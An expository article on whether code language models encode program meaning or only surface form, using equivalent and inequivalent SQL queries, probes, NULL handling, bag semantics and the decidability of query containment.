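# Do language models represent what code means, or only how it is written?

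## Queries, programs and the inside of a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text. Its training text usually includes a great deal of program code, and the resulting models write, explain and repair software. Unlike most prose, code can be run by a computer, so every program has both a *surface form*, the words, names, order and layout in which it is written, and a *semantics*, which is what it does. A model that processes a program might store something about what the program does, or it might store only a very detailed account of the wording, which would often be enough to continue the text plausibly. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) turned this doubt into a testable hypothesis that language models of code trained only to predict the next piece of text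 do not model the formal semantics of the programming language. Database queries are short programs that allow an unusually clean version of the same test.

### One table and three queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Its *schema* declares which tables exist, which columns each table has, what kind of value each column holds and what rules the rows must obey. The schema used here has a single table, Orders(cust, item, price), in which each row records a customer, the item that customer ordered and the price:

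| cust | item | price |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | pen | 10 |
| Ben | pen | 12 |
| Cleo | ink | 10 |
| Dev | ink | 25 |

SQL (Structured Query Language) is the standard language for getting data out of such tables. In a basic query, SELECT introduces the columns wanted, FROM the table, and WHERE a condition that a row must meet. Someone who wants the customers who ordered a pen at a price of 10 can write query A:

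```sql
SELECT cust FROM Orders WHERE item = 'pen' AND price = 10
```

Ana's row meets both conditions. Ben's fails on price, Cleo's on item and Dev's on both, so the answer is Ana. Query B reaches the same customers by a different route:

```sql
SELECT o.cust FROM (SELECT * FROM Orders WHERE price = 10) o WHERE o.item = 'pen'
```

The part in brackets is a query of its own. The star stands for "all columns", so this inner query keeps Ana's and Cleo's rows whole. The letter o is a temporary name for that intermediate table, and the outer query then keeps only its pen rows. The answer is again Ana. Query C is A with one word changed:

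```sql
SELECT cust FROM Orders WHERE item = 'pen' OR price = 10
```

Now a row needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and the answer is Ana, Ben and Cleo.

Running two queries once is weak evidence that they mean the same thing. If Ben's and Cleo's rows were deleted, C would return only Ana, as A does. A and B return the same answer whatever rows the table holds, because filtering by price and then by item keeps the same rows as filtering by both at once. Two queries are *equivalent* if they return the same answer on every database the schema allows, so A and B are equivalent. The four rows above are a *counterexample* to the equivalence of A and C, meaning a database on which their answers differ. Yet A is worded more like C than like B. A and C share eleven of their twelve words, while B has sixteen words, with a second SELECT and no AND.

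### Tokens, hidden states and probes

Before a model processes a query, a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, the units the model reads. Frequent words usually stay whole and rarer ones are split into parts, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes for the Pythia models. The splits differ between models. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). In query A, SELECT is likely to be one token, while an abbreviated column name such as cust may or may not be. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token.

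A stack of layers refines these vectors. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the vector after each layer as the sum of the vector before it, a contribution from attention and a contribution from a feed-forward network. Attention draws on the vectors of other tokens, and the feed-forward network transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied two models whose hidden states hold 2,048 numbers each, sampling them at five depths between layer 1 and layer 40. Through attention, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. So in any model of this kind, the hidden states for A and C are identical up to and including 'pen', and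 can differ only from AND or OR onwards.

Researchers can't read a hidden state by eye, so they train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts one property from hidden states, without changing the model. They run the model on many programs where they already know the property, record the hidden states, fit the classifier on some of the programs and score it on the others. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) did this for data types (whole number, text, list and so on). Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 small programs in each of three versions, one in Java and two in Python, and took the hidden state at a point where the model had to fill in a missing function name. From this, their probe, which computes only weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, had to pick the type of the function's argument out of eight, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The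 best probes were right almost every time when tested on the version they had been trained on. The variable names in these programs were randomised so that they would not reveal the types. When Gorgone and Carcassi then chose names that contradicted the types, the probes' scores on those same versions fell by 9 to 23 percentage points, so their accuracy depended partly on naming. A high score also does not show whether the model uses the property.

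### Is A closer to B or to C?

Run the same model on all three queries and take one vector for each. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors u and v and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The question is then whether A's vector is closer to that of B, which means the same thing as A, or to that of C, which is written almost the same way.

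The method used to get one vector per query can bias the result. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the hidden states of all the tokens in a program. For A and C, about two thirds of the terms in that average are identical, since eight of the twelve words come before the AND or the OR. This makes the two averages more similar, whatever the queries mean. Using only the last token avoids the averaging, but A and C both end in 10 while B ends in a quotation mark. Putting a semicolon after all three queries removes that difference. The choice of layer also matters, as Silva and colleagues' probes generally did worst at layer 1 and best in the middle layers.

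If A is closer to C, wording dominates the arrangement of queries at that layer. Meaning could still be present, and a probe might find it, because a vector of 2,048 numbers has room for a small component that separates A from C while the shared words account for most of the cosine similarity.

If A turns out closer to B than to C, the result is harder to attribute to wording, because A is worded much more like C. But it would not prove that the model represents meaning, because hidden states that react strongly to the token OR would also place C far from both A and B, even if they held no information about the queries' answers. Researchers can test for this with queries that contain OR but mean the same as A. For example, the condition NOT (item <> 'pen' OR price <> 10), where <> means "is not equal to", selects exactly the rows that A selects. Closeness to B would be persuasive only with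 a large collection of such cases, in which words like OR appear both in queries that share A's meaning and in queries that don't.

Some networks arrange code mostly by function, and others mostly by its author's habits of style. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen embedding models, which are networks that turn a text into one vector, and looked at each program's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. With the model CodeR, the ten included a solution to the same problem in another programming language 99.6 percent of the time and, in a separate search, another program by the same author 48.1 percent of the time. With Llama-Embed-8B, the figures were 14.2 and 97.3 percent. Across the fourteen models, those better at one task were generally worse at the other (a correlation of −0.93). Developers train embedding models to put related texts near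 each other, so these results do not show how a model that learns by predicting the next token arranges code.

### Why ordinary code hides the answer

Programmers copy and adapt code, so in everyday code, programs that look alike usually do much the same thing. The standard categories of duplicated code, or "clones", reflect this. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) lists four, of which three are near-copies: the same text with different layout or comments, with different names or values, or with some statements added, removed or changed. The fourth category, semantic clones, covers programs that do the same thing but need not look alike.

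Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give three Python functions that relate to each other much as A, B and C do. The first checks for palindromes by comparing letters from the two ends. The second changes one comparison from "not equal" to "equal", which makes it 0.99 similar to the first in surface form and 0.00 similar in behaviour. The third compares the text with its own reversal, and is 0.48 similar to the first in form and 1.00 in behaviour. Such cases are rare in the data researchers normally use. Among 854 pairs from an existing test collection, Dristi and Dwyer found 59 that looked clearly different but behaved alike, and none that looked nearly the same but behaved differently.

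That gap means a measure of wording can be mistaken for a measure of meaning. Dristi and Dwyer tested four automatic scores of code similarity. They divided each score's average on equivalent pairs by its average on non-equivalent pairs, so a useful score should give a ratio above 1. All four did when the non-equivalent pairs were solutions to unrelated problems, and CrystalBLEU's ratio was 8.60. Dristi and Dwyer then replaced the unrelated programs with slightly altered copies that gave different outputs on every tested input. All four ratios fell below 1, and CrystalBLEU's fell to 0.40. The ratio for CodeBERTScore, which compares vectors from a language model and is therefore closest to the comparison of A, B and C, fell from 1.25 to 0.90.

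Comparisons of vectors have the same problem. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) compares code before and after its variables are renamed, finds middle layers where the two versions stay close, and takes this as a sign that those layers hold the logic of the algorithm. But renaming keeps the program's keywords, order and layout, so a record of surface form could also produce much of that closeness. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) reports similarities of typically 0.97 to 0.99 between functions with a security flaw and their repaired versions. The repair leaves most of the behaviour and most of the text unchanged, so there are two reasons to expect a high figure, and the figure alone cannot separate them. A high similarity means little without other pairs to compare it with. In Dristi and Dwyer's data, CodeBERTScore gave even solutions to unrelated problems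 an average of 0.71.

Names also link form to meaning, because programmers choose names that describe what the code does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing the programs' behaviour, then had a model predict their output. On one set of competition problems, the share of correct first attempts fell from 85.4 to 71.2 percent. The names should not have mattered to that task, so some of the model's apparent skill on the original programs came from them.

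### Why SQL

SQL makes it practical to separate what code means from how it is written. Queries are short, and everyday ones have no loops, so a researcher can write an equivalent query that looks very different, or change the meaning with a single word, and be sure whether the two queries are equivalent. A, B and C also share their table name, column names and constants, so descriptive naming cannot explain a preference for B over C. *Functional Entropy* (2026) lists differences in wording that never change a query's meaning, such as capital letters in keywords, comments, and the order of two conditions joined by AND. It also lists small differences that can change the meaning, such as the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicate rows from an answer.

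SQL is also in real use, unlike a purpose-built toy language. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 58.6 percent of respondents used SQL, slightly more than used Python. In *TinySQL*, Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025) chose the language for research on the insides of models because it combines formal structure with practical use. They trained small models to turn English requests into queries. On the simplest tasks, where the request used the exact column names, a model copied the names from the request without having to match them against the schema. Harrasse and colleagues had to add versions with synonyms ("earnings" for a column named salary) to block this shortcut. Researchers who use SQL therefore still have to choose queries that exclude surface cues.

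SQL has a precise theory of when two queries are equivalent, which most programming languages cannot offer. Two Python functions that give the same output on two thousand test inputs may still differ on the next one. For queries as simple as A and B, an algorithm can prove that they return the same result on every possible Orders table, without running them on any data.

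## What it means for two queries to mean the same thing

Write Q(D) for the answer that a query Q returns on a database D. In this notation, Q1 and Q2 are equivalent under a schema if

Q1(D) = Q2(D) for every database D that the schema allows.

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database, including those with empty tables and those with tables of any finite size that will never occur in practice. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) points out that refuting an equivalence, which takes one counterexample, is therefore a different task from proving it, which requires covering every case.

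The formula does not specify what Q(D) is. Guagliardo and Libkin (2017) point out in *A Formal Semantics of SQL Queries, Its Validation, and Applications* that the SQL standard is written in ordinary prose and that vendors interpret parts of it differently. They defined Q(D) mathematically for the core of the language and checked the definition against two real database systems on a large number of random queries. Small differences between systems can change whether two queries mean the same thing. For example, MySQL ignores capitalization by default when it compares text and SQLite does not (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *LLM-SQL-Solver*), so the conditions item = 'pen' and item = 'Pen' select the same rows in MySQL and different rows in SQLite.

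Even within one system, whether two queries are equivalent can depend on how one treats duplicate rows, constraints, missing values, row order and errors. Queries A and B from the previous section are equivalent however these are treated, but for many other pairs the answer depends on the treatment chosen.

### Duplicates

Take two new queries on the Orders table, J and K:

```sql
J:  SELECT a.cust FROM Orders a JOIN Orders b ON a.cust = b.cust
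K:  SELECT cust FROM Orders
```

K lists the customer of every order. J joins the Orders table to itself, keeps the pairs of rows with the same customer, and lists that customer once per pair. We assume for now that every order has a customer. In the four-row table used so far, each customer has one order, so each row matches only itself, and J and K return the same four names.

Now suppose that the table holds two orders by Ana and nothing else:

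| cust | item | price |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | pen | 10 |
| Ana | ink | 25 |

K returns Ana twice. J returns her four times, for the pairs pen–pen, pen–ink, ink–pen and ink–ink. In general, a customer with n orders appears n times in K's answer and n² times in J's, and these numbers are equal only when n is 0 or 1.

Under *bag semantics*, two answers are the same only if each row occurs equally often in both, so J and K are not equivalent. Under *set semantics*, only the presence of a row matters, so J and K are equivalent. SQL programmers choose set semantics by writing DISTINCT. With DISTINCT in both queries, J and K return the same answer on every table. Each customer in K's answer is also in J's because any row can pair with itself, and each customer in J's answer is also in K's because J takes names only from Orders.

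Database theory usually treats tables as sets, but SQL keeps duplicates by default, according to the SELECT documentation for the open-source database system PostgreSQL. Guagliardo and Libkin's reasons for keeping them are that removing duplicates takes computing time and that later analysis may need the number of copies. For example, counting Ana's orders gives 2 from K's output and 4 from J's.

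A query can also remove duplicates in one place and count them in another. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) studies such mixtures, and its opening example carries over to Orders:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT cust FROM Orders
SELECT cust FROM (SELECT DISTINCT cust, item FROM Orders) d
```

The query that starts with SELECT DISTINCT lists each customer once, while the other lists each customer once for every different item they ordered. The two queries return the same result on any table with a single row, but they return different results on a table that contains Ana's two orders.

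### Constraints

Adding the line UNIQUE (cust) to the schema forbids two orders by the same customer. Then n can't exceed 1, so J and K are equivalent under bag semantics too, although their text has not changed. The queries would still differ on the table with Ana's two orders, but the schema no longer allows that table, so it is not a counterexample.

A constraint excludes the databases that violate it. Adding one can therefore make two queries equivalent but can never break an equivalence, while dropping one can break it. Some constraints have no effect on a given pair. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* notes that a declared key may leave every counterexample in place. For example, if the schema requires only that each combination of customer and item be unique, Ana may still order both a pen and ink, so J and K still differ.

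In real software, whether two queries mean the same thing can depend on the database schema. Ke, Li and Li (2027), in *Logos*, work through two queries from the discussion platform Discourse that both fetch active users in group 8861. The first tests whether a user's number is IN the list of the group's members, so it returns each matching user once, however many membership rows that user has in the group. The second joins users to membership rows and returns one copy of the user for each match. The queries agree because the schema declares each combination of group and user unique, so a user has at most one matching row. Without that declaration, an accidental second membership row would make the join return the user twice.

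Whether two queries are equivalent therefore depends on the schema. A person or a model given only J and K does not have enough information to tell whether they are equivalent.

### Missing values

SQL marks a missing value with NULL. PostgreSQL's *Comparison Functions and Operators* describes NULL as an unknown value, so 7 = NULL is neither true nor false. NULL = NULL isn't true either, because two unknown values may or may not be the same. SQL therefore uses *three-valued logic*, with the truth values true, false and unknown, and WHERE keeps a row only if its condition is true.

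Consider K with a condition that looks harmless:

```sql
SELECT cust FROM Orders WHERE item = item
```

If the item in Dev's row is NULL, K returns all four customers, but this query returns only Ana, Ben and Cleo. For Dev, item = item is unknown, because SQL compares only the two values, even when both sides name the same column.

Unknown results then combine with others as follows, and NOT unknown is again unknown:

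| p | q | p AND q | p OR q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The bottom row shows why the condition A = B OR A <> B is not true when A or B is NULL, even though it looks as if it must hold. The example comes from *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020). But if the schema declares item NOT NULL, item = item is true for every row, so adding it to K changes nothing.

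J and K need the same protection on cust. *Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2020) discusses a pair that is J and K with DISTINCT, under other names. The pair comes from work on HoTTSQL, a system for proving queries equivalent, where it was an easy example of equivalence. The two queries are equivalent on databases without NULLs, the only kind HoTTSQL covers. But on a table whose only value is NULL, the join returns nothing because its comparison is never true, while the plain query returns the NULL.

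Guagliardo and Libkin give a case with three ways to ask for the values in a table R that are not in a table S. Without NULLs, all three agree. With R = {1, NULL} and S = {NULL}, each gives a different answer:

- **NOT IN** returns nothing. Comparing 1 with the NULL in S gives unknown, and so does comparing NULL with NULL, so no value of R passes the test.
- **NOT EXISTS**, with an inner query that looks for an equal value in S, returns both 1 and NULL. The inner query never finds a row for which equality is true, so there is nothing to exclude.
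- **EXCEPT** returns 1. SQL's set operations treat two NULLs as the same value, unlike WHERE, so the NULL in S cancels the one in R.

According to Libkin and Peterfreund, several textbooks describe replacing IN subqueries with EXISTS subqueries, so a programmer who follows standard advice could overlook NULLs and change a query's meaning. Language models can also overlook NULLs. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) shows two queries that a model judged equivalent although they differ when one column is NULL.

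Most queries are less sensitive to how SQL handles NULLs. Libkin and Peterfreund examined the queries in two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS, and found that a large majority would give the same results under ordinary two-valued logic as under SQL's three-valued logic. But equivalent queries must give the same results on every database the schema allows, so two queries are not equivalent if a NULL in just one of those databases makes their results differ.

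### Row order and errors

Without an ORDER BY clause, a database system may return rows in any order, and PostgreSQL's *Sorting Rows* warns users not to rely on the order they see. On the original four-row table, K may return its four names in any of 24 orders. Adding ORDER BY price leaves only two possible orders, because Ana and Cleo tie at 10 and come first, followed by Ben and then Dev. The two versions of K are equivalent only if row order is ignored.

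LIMIT cuts an answer off after a given number of rows, so row order also affects which rows come back. K with LIMIT 3 may return any three of the four customers. Q(D) is then a collection of permitted answers, and the equation in the definition has to compare collections. Ke and colleagues require each permitted answer of one query to match a permitted answer of the other, in both directions. Both Discourse queries end in LIMIT 20. If 21 users qualify, each query may leave out any one of them, so both have the same 21 possible selections of users. A single run of each could still return different users, so different outputs on the same database are not always a counterexample.

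Errors raise a similar problem. Suppose a shop gives some items away, so that price can be 0, and someone writes:

```sql
SELECT cust FROM Orders WHERE price > 0 AND 100 / price > 5
```

The condition price > 0 seems to guard against division by zero, but SQL doesn't promise to check it before dividing. PostgreSQL's manual calls a condition of this form untrustworthy for that reason, and Tom Lane, in the mailing-list thread *BUG #19059*, quotes the SQL standard as leaving each system free to evaluate expressions from left to right or not. The manual's remedy is a CASE expression, which in this example would be:

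```sql
SELECT cust FROM Orders
WHERE CASE WHEN price > 0 THEN 100 / price > 5 ELSE false END
```

Whenever both queries finish, they return the same customers. On a table with a free item, the AND version may stop with an error, but the CASE version will not. Ke and colleagues' main definition treats errors as possible outcomes, so the queries would not be equivalent under it. They would be equivalent under a definition that compares only successful answers.

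### Agreement in tests, shared intent and speed

Checking two queries on a test database is much easier than proving them equivalent, and researchers often settle for it. In text-to-SQL research, where a model turns a question in English into a query, a common score compares the output of the model's query with that of a reference query on one database. Zhao and colleagues point out that if no row meets either query's conditions, both return nothing and appear to match. On the four-row Orders table, searches for item = 'cap' and price = 99 both return nothing, so they would be counted as the same query.

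Zhao and colleagues also define a looser relation, *pragmatic equivalence*, which holds when the outputs of two queries give the intended user the same practical information, even if format or details differ. Their main example is an old mistake in query rewriting known as the COUNT bug. The original query counts the early shipments of each part separately and lists the parts whose quantity in stock equals that count. The rewritten query first builds a table of counts, grouped by part, and then looks up each part there. If a part has zero stock and no early shipments, the original query lists it because both numbers are 0. The rewritten query leaves the part out because grouping creates no entry for a part without early shipments.

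The two queries are not equivalent, and Zhao and colleagues say that a database system should fix such a flaw at once. Yet they class the pair as pragmatically equivalent, arguing that even experts overlooked the difference. In the examples they show to models, they go further and count a query for players' country of birth as equivalent to one for their city of birth. That may suit someone who wants a rough idea of where players come from, but it would be wrong for someone counting players by country. Pragmatic equivalence depends on the user's purpose, and no proof or counterexample can settle it. Zhao and colleagues labeled 70 pairs by majority vote, with at least three SQL experts judging each pair.

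Equivalence also doesn't depend on speed. Database optimizers rely on this when they replace a query with an equivalent one that runs faster, as *Bound to be Complete* (2026) explains. Ke and colleagues cite a reported case in which rewriting made a query 100 times faster. Lane's thread began with a complaint about a 45-fold slowdown, which the person reporting it blamed on PostgreSQL's failure to evaluate the quicker of two expressions first. If running time were part of a query's meaning, almost no rewrite would preserve that meaning. A rewrite meant only to make a query faster can also change its answer. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which language models proposed more than 3,100 rewrites of production queries, and roughly a third returned different results from the original.

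### From queries to programs

For programs in general, inputs take the place of databases. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, call two pieces of code observationally equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error and have the same effects on the outside world. They add a condition that basic queries do not need: if one halts, so must the other. Both of these Python functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

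```python
def f(n):
    total = 0
    while n != 0:
        total = total + n
        n = n - 1
    return total

def g(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

For n = 3, f and g both return 6, and they agree on every whole number from 0 upwards. For n = −1, g returns 0, but f runs forever because it counts down from −1 and never reaches 0. Whether f and g are equivalent depends on which inputs the program allows, much as whether J and K are equivalent depends on the schema.

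Data types can matter in the same way. Mahmud and colleagues point out that replacing a + b with b + a is safe for numbers but not for text, where + joins one string to the end of another. They built 14 kinds of rewrite meant to preserve behaviour and applied each one throughout three large Python projects. The outcomes of all roughly 43,000 tests stayed the same, which they call evidence, but not proof, that the rewrites preserve behaviour.

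This input-output notion leaves out the steps between input and output. A finer notion defines a program's meaning as its *trace*, the sequence of states it passes through as it runs. A state records the values of the program's variables at one moment. When f runs on 3, the variable total takes the values 0, 3, 5 and 6. In a version that counts up from 1, total would take the values 0, 1, 3 and 6. The function g keeps no running total and instead computes 12 and halves it. All three return 6, but each has a different trace.

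How detailed a trace is depends on what we choose to include in a state. Renaming the variable `total` doesn't change the trace if states include only values, but it does if they also include variable names. In that case, the program's "meaning" includes part of its surface form.

Two queries can also reach the same answer by different steps. Query B filters by price and then by item. Its first step leaves Ana's and Cleo's rows, whereas the first step of a version that filters by item first would leave Ana's and Ben's. But a database system need not follow the steps in the text. According to its manual, PostgreSQL extensively reprocesses WHERE conditions when planning a query and may reorganise them in any way that Boolean algebra permits. A query's text fixes the answer much more firmly than it fixes the steps a system takes, so the input-output notion is the natural one for SQL.

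Saying that a language model "represents the meaning" of a program could refer to either notion, and each needs a different test. A probe that recovers the running total partway through f would be evidence that the model tracks f's steps, but it would not show that the model has any information linking f to g. Conversely, a model whose hidden states closely followed each program's steps might place f and g far apart because their steps differ. Researchers who measured only the closeness between equivalent programs would then conclude that the model had not represented the meaning, when it had represented a more detailed version of it.

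## When equivalence can be decided and when it cannot

An algorithm decides equivalence if it takes any two queries, always stops, and always gives the right answer. It can't test the queries on every database, because there are infinitely many. For some kinds of query, testing one well-chosen database is enough, but no algorithm decides equivalence for all of SQL. Tables below contain no NULLs unless the text mentions them.

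### Queries that supply their own test

A *conjunctive query* only selects rows, joins tables and picks out columns, with its conditions linked by AND. Database theorists write such a query as a list of patterns. Each pattern names a table and puts a variable or a fixed value in every column, and a variable that occurs twice must take the same value both times. With DISTINCT added to both, J and K from the previous section become:

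J(c) ← Orders(c, i₁, p₁), Orders(c, i₂, p₂)

K(c) ← Orders(c, i, p)

The variable before the arrow is the output. J returns a customer c whenever each pattern fits some row of the table, and the same row may fit both.

A query Q2 *contains* Q1, written Q1 ⊆ Q2, if on every database each row of Q1's answer is also in Q2's. Under set semantics, two queries are equivalent exactly when each contains the other. In 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved that Q1 ⊆ Q2 holds exactly when there is a *homomorphism* from Q2 to Q1. A homomorphism replaces every variable of Q2 with a variable or value of Q1, leaving fixed values unchanged, so that each pattern of Q2 becomes a pattern of Q1 and the output of Q2 becomes the output of Q1.

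To show J ⊆ K, we need a homomorphism from K to J. Mapping c to c, i to i₁ and p to p₁ works because it turns K's only pattern into J's first. To show K ⊆ J, we need a homomorphism from J to K. Mapping c to c, both item variables to i and both price variables to p works because it turns both of J's patterns into K's. J and K therefore contain each other and are equivalent under set semantics.

The condition on the output does real work. Let Q1 return everyone who ordered a pen, provided that somebody ordered ink, and let Q2 return everyone who ordered ink:

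Q1(c) ← Orders(c, 'pen', p), Orders(d, 'ink', q)

Q2(d) ← Orders(d, 'ink', q)

Q2 does not contain Q1, even though Q2's pattern occurs word for word in Q1. A homomorphism would have to map Q2's output, d, to Q1's output, c, and Q1 has no pattern in which c ordered ink. This result is correct, because people who order pens need not order ink.

*Finite Model Theory Lecture 5* (2025), a set of university slides, proves the theorem in a few lines. The proof treats each variable in Q1's patterns as an ordinary value, which turns the patterns into a small database called the *canonical database* of Q1. K's canonical database has one row, with customer "c", item "i" and price "p". K returns "c" on this database, so if J contains K, J must return "c" too. J returns "c" only if its patterns fit the row, and a way of fitting them is a homomorphism from J to K.

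The other half of the proof starts from a homomorphism from J to K. Suppose K returns Ana on some real database, so K's pattern fits one of her rows. The homomorphism followed by this fit maps J's patterns to the same row, so J returns Ana as well.

One database is enough because the canonical database contains only what Q1 needs to return a row. Its values are all different except where Q1 requires them to be equal. A query that returns the row here therefore relies only on features present in every database where Q1 returns a row.

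When containment fails, the canonical database is a counterexample. For example, the query P(c) ← Orders(c, 'pen', p) does not contain K. On K's one-row database, K returns "c" but P returns nothing, because the row's item is "i", not 'pen'. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* notes that two inequivalent queries of this kind always differ on some database with at most one row per pattern.

Finding a homomorphism can still be slow. If Q2 has 20 variables and each can map to any of 20 variables in Q1, there are 20²⁰ candidates, or about 10²⁶. Each one is quick to check, and problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP. Chandra and Merlin showed that containment and equivalence of conjunctive queries are *NP-complete*, so a fast algorithm for either would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

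Map colouring shows why containment can be hard to decide. Suppose two queries on a table Differ(a, b) only test whether a match exists. Query T has six patterns, Differ(r, g), Differ(g, r) and so on, one for each ordered pair of different colours from r, g and b. Query G has a pattern Differ(x, y) for each pair of neighbouring countries on a map. A homomorphism from G to T gives every country a colour, and neighbours never share one because T has no pattern that pairs a colour with itself. So G contains T exactly when three colours are enough for the map, and deciding that is NP-complete.

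Conjunctive queries also have a standard form, called the *core*. Morvan (2025), in *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures*, describes how to find it by removing one variable at a time, keeping the smaller query whenever it is equivalent to the original, and stopping when no more variables can be removed. The order of removal doesn't affect the core, except for the names of its variables. For example, this procedure removes J's second pattern, which leaves K. Two conjunctive queries are equivalent under set semantics exactly when their cores are the same up to variable names.

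### Adding OR

The first section's query C returns customers whose item is a pen or whose price is 10, so it is a union of two conjunctive queries:

C₁(c) ← Orders(c, 'pen', p)

C₂(c) ← Orders(c, i, 10)

One union contains another exactly when each member of the second is contained in some member of the first. Query A, with the single pattern Orders(c, 'pen', 10), is contained in C because C₁ contains it. For A to contain C, it would have to contain both C₁ and C₂. The canonical database of C₁ is one pen order at an unspecified price. If that price is anything but 10, as with Ben's pen at 12, A returns nothing, so A does not contain C₁.

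The lecture proves this rule by running the larger union on the canonical database of each member of the smaller union. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) states that the problem remains NP-complete for unions under set semantics. Conditions such as i₁ <> i₂ make it harder because they depend on whether two variables have the same value, so a test has to consider the various ways in which values can coincide. An algorithm still exists, but the problem moves up to the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP.

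### Counting copies

Under bag semantics, the number of copies of a row equals the number of ways a query's patterns fit the table. In 1993 Surajit Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi showed that two conjunctive queries are equivalent in this sense only if they are *isomorphic*, meaning that renaming the variables turns one into the other, pattern for pattern. J has two patterns and K has one, so they are not equivalent, which agrees with the n² and n copies found earlier. Deciding whether two queries are isomorphic is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, which most theorists expect to be easier than NP-complete problems.

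Under bag semantics, Q2 contains Q1 if every row occurs in Q2's answer at least as often as in Q1's. So J contains K, because n is never more than n², but K does not contain J. Nobody knows whether an algorithm exists for deciding containment, although it looks easier than equivalence, which requires containment in both directions. Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero (2026), in *Attacking Diophantus*, describe the problem as open after more than thirty years, and Badia and colleagues listed it as open in October 2026.

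The set-semantics proof fails when duplicate rows count. It uses the homomorphism to turn each fit of Q1 into a fit of Q2, but different fits of Q1 may become the same fit of Q2. Ana has two orders, so J has four fits, one for each pair that its join produces. The homomorphism from K to J keeps only the first order of each pair, so the four fits of J become two fits of K. This shows that K returns Ana, but not that it returns her as often as J does.

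Under set semantics, Q1 ⊆ Q2 holds exactly when Q1 is equivalent to the conjunction of Q1 and Q2, so an algorithm for equivalence also decides containment. Under bag semantics, this test fails because taking the conjunction multiplies the two queries' counts. An algorithm for containment would still decide equivalence, but the known algorithm for equivalence does not decide containment.

Behind this lies a difference between equations and inequalities. Take two one-column tables, X with x rows and Y with y rows, and these two queries, in which UNION ALL joins two answers and keeps all duplicates:

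```sql
SELECT 1 FROM X, Y      UNION ALL  SELECT 1 FROM X, Y
SELECT 1 FROM X a, X b  UNION ALL  SELECT 1 FROM Y a, Y b
```

The first query returns 2xy copies of the number 1, and the second returns x² + y² copies. We can check whether the queries are equivalent by comparing the two polynomials term by term. They differ, so the queries are not equivalent. For example, when x = 1 and y = 0, the first returns no copies and the second returns one. The first query is contained in the second if 2xy ≤ x² + y² for all whole numbers x and y. This is true because (x − y)² is never negative, but it takes some insight to see that.

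No algorithm can decide bag containment for all unions of queries. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, Hilbert asked for a method to tell whether a polynomial equation P = 0 has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that none exists. The equation has no solution exactly when P² ≥ 1 for all whole numbers. Moving the negative terms of P² to the other side gives an inequality between two polynomials with only positive coefficients. For any such polynomial, there is a UNION ALL query that returns a row as many times as the polynomial's value. An algorithm for bag containment of unions would therefore solve Hilbert's problem. Konstantinidis and colleagues credit this result to Ioannidis and Ramakrishnan (1995).

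Without UNION ALL, the construction gives only single products such as x²y, which are easy to compare. But joins allow more complicated counts, so the case of plain conjunctive queries is unresolved. Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2025), in *Bag Semantics Query Containment*, extended the undecidability results toward this case by constructing conjunctive queries that approximate a given union. Konstantinidis and colleagues found an algorithm that works when Q1 belongs to a class they call join-uniform, Q2 is any conjunctive query, and both queries only test whether a match exists. Its worst-case running time is extremely long. *Time to Move on* (2026) predicts that any algorithm found for the general case would be completely impractical.

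The results so far, as Badia and colleagues report them, look like this:

| Kind of query | Equivalence or containment, set semantics | Equivalence, bag semantics | Containment, bag semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | decidable | decidable | open |
| Unions of conjunctive | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Conjunctive with <> | decidable | decidable | undecidable |

The gap matters less than it might seem for a study of meaning in language models. Such a study needs pairs of queries with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings, so only equivalence has to be decidable.

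### Queries that remove some duplicates and count others

Small counterexamples are harder to guarantee when queries mix the two semantics. Take the previous section's example, here called L and M:

```sql
L:  SELECT DISTINCT cust FROM Orders
M:  SELECT cust FROM (SELECT DISTINCT cust, item FROM Orders) d
```

No one-row database tells these queries apart, even though each has a single pattern, which would make one row enough under the rule for pure set queries or pure bag queries. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* examines how large a database may have to be to separate such queries. Before that paper, it was not clear that this size had a computable limit.

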